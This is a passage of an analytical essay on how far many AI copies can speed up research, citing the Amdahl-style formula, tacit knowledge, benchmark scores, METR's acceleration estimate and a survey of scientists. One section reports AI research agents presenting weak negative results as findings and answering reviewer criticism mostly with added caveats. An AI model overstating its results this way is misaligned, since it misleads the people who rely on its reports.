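The main objection is that a company doesn't get far by adding workers who can all do the same part of the job. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of work, and AI copies can do 60 of those days' worth ten times as fast. The project now takes 46 days, because the other 40 days of work remain. With an unlimited number of infinitely fast copies it still takes 40. In general, if copies can do a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

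$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Raising the share of the work that copies can do from 60% to 90%, at the same tenfold speed, cuts the project to 19 days. So the range of work a copy can do usually matters more than the number of copies, and adding copies doesn't widen that range. Copies of one model also have the same weaknesses, while engineers from different schools and factories have different ones and can often cover for each other.

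Some of the remaining work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and rarely write down. Even the trainees Taiwan sent to RCA, who already knew electronics, needed months inside RCA's plants. A model trained on public text can't have learned what the staff of a particular chip plant know. This limits the first copy in a plant more than the hundredth, because the first can write down what it learns for later copies to use.

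Even with many more AI copies, growth may be limited mainly by how quickly people and organisations can use them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that its use in safety-critical work lags far behind what it can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will keep improving quickly but that people and organisations will still set the pace. Its example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

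Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could become faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. So their disagreement with Davidson or Shulman is narrower than it looks. Both sides accept that bottlenecks exist, but they disagree about how quickly AI and people can remove them.

### How much can AI copies do now?

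The fastest change is in the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a faster improvement than any human workforce has made in that time. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about half as much.

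More than half the time, a client still gets a worse result than the professional's, and somebody has to check every project to find the good ones. Freelance projects also suit a worker who doesn't know the firm, because a client can describe them to a stranger.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured how often agents completed research tasks that OpenAI staff gave them. Between March and October, the share completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

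Agents' success rates varied widely by task. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed 75% of the time at writing code to run finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to become a tighter limit.

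#### What is an agent's workday worth?

OpenAI's November figures also allow a rough comparison of an AI copy with a trained person. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents replace four people. The six would together run about 34 agent workdays each day, so it takes roughly eight or nine agent workdays to replace one person's workday. By this estimate, an hour of an agent's time was worth about an eighth of an hour of a researcher's.

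We shouldn't rely heavily on this number. It combines an average with the answer to a hypothetical question, and agents may be idle or duplicating each other's work for some of those hours. Later models may do better, and other engineers could get more or less out of agents than AI researchers do. But the number does show how far a count of copies, or of the hours they run, can overstate the human labour they replace.

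#### Is research getting faster?

More output per researcher should eventually lead to faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to measure that. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

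*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from this that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

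That extrapolation is much less certain than the speed-up. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

The formula for a partly automated job gives another check. Anthropic estimated, partly from Claude's own ratings, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude had done that 26% instantly and had not helped with anything else, the work as a whole would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.9 is possible only if Claude also made the people doing the rest considerably faster, or if something besides AI contributed more than METR thought.

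#### Open-ended research

Most of these measurements use tasks with clear answers, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on open-ended questions. These were the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

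The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

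Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, and saw nearly all the same failures. This is direct evidence for the objection that copies have the same gaps, and it suggests that different models share some of them. More copies of Opus 4.8 would probably have produced more papers of the same quality.

The test covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions. The models tested are no longer the best available. Scores on freelance projects changed so much in 13 months that a result from the summer of 2026 is a weak guide to 2027.

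#### Scientists' backlogs

In a September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours a week and use the saved time equally well, they can do about 21% more work. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues, who reported the survey in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, concluded that as early stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

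That fits Kapoor and colleagues' argument, but a backlog can also grow while research speeds up, for example if scientists test 20% more hypotheses and think of 40% more. The survey recorded scientists' impressions and didn't measure how many hypotheses they tested.

Checking results takes time even in mathematics, where nobody has to run a trial. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, many with formal versions. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

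### Which findings would settle the disagreement?

The evidence so far favours the smaller estimate for open-ended work and for work that depends on experiments, and the larger one for well-defined tasks on a computer. The second category is growing quickly. These results would show whether it is likely to take over the first:

| What to measure | If copies add a great deal | If other limits dominate |
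|---|---|---|
| Papers by current models on unpublished research questions, with more papers and reviewers who don't know the author | Reviewers accept a fair share | Reviewers reject them for the same reasons as in 2026 |
| The success rate when many copies try the same task | It keeps rising with the number of copies | It levels off early, because the copies fail at the same step |
| A company's research progress as agent hours rise and its computing power stays the same | It speeds up further | It flattens |
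| Hypotheses that scientists test each year | They rise about as fast as hypotheses proposed | They barely change while backlogs grow |
| Time from a new drug candidate to approval | It shortens substantially | It stays about the same |

The third measurement is the hardest to get, because AI companies rarely keep their computing power constant. METR's study was not a controlled experiment, and a company's agents, chips and staff all change together, much as the inputs to Soviet industry did after 1928. But an AI company could run an experiment that no government training engineers could, by giving randomly chosen teams several times as many agents as the others for a few months and comparing what the two groups produced.
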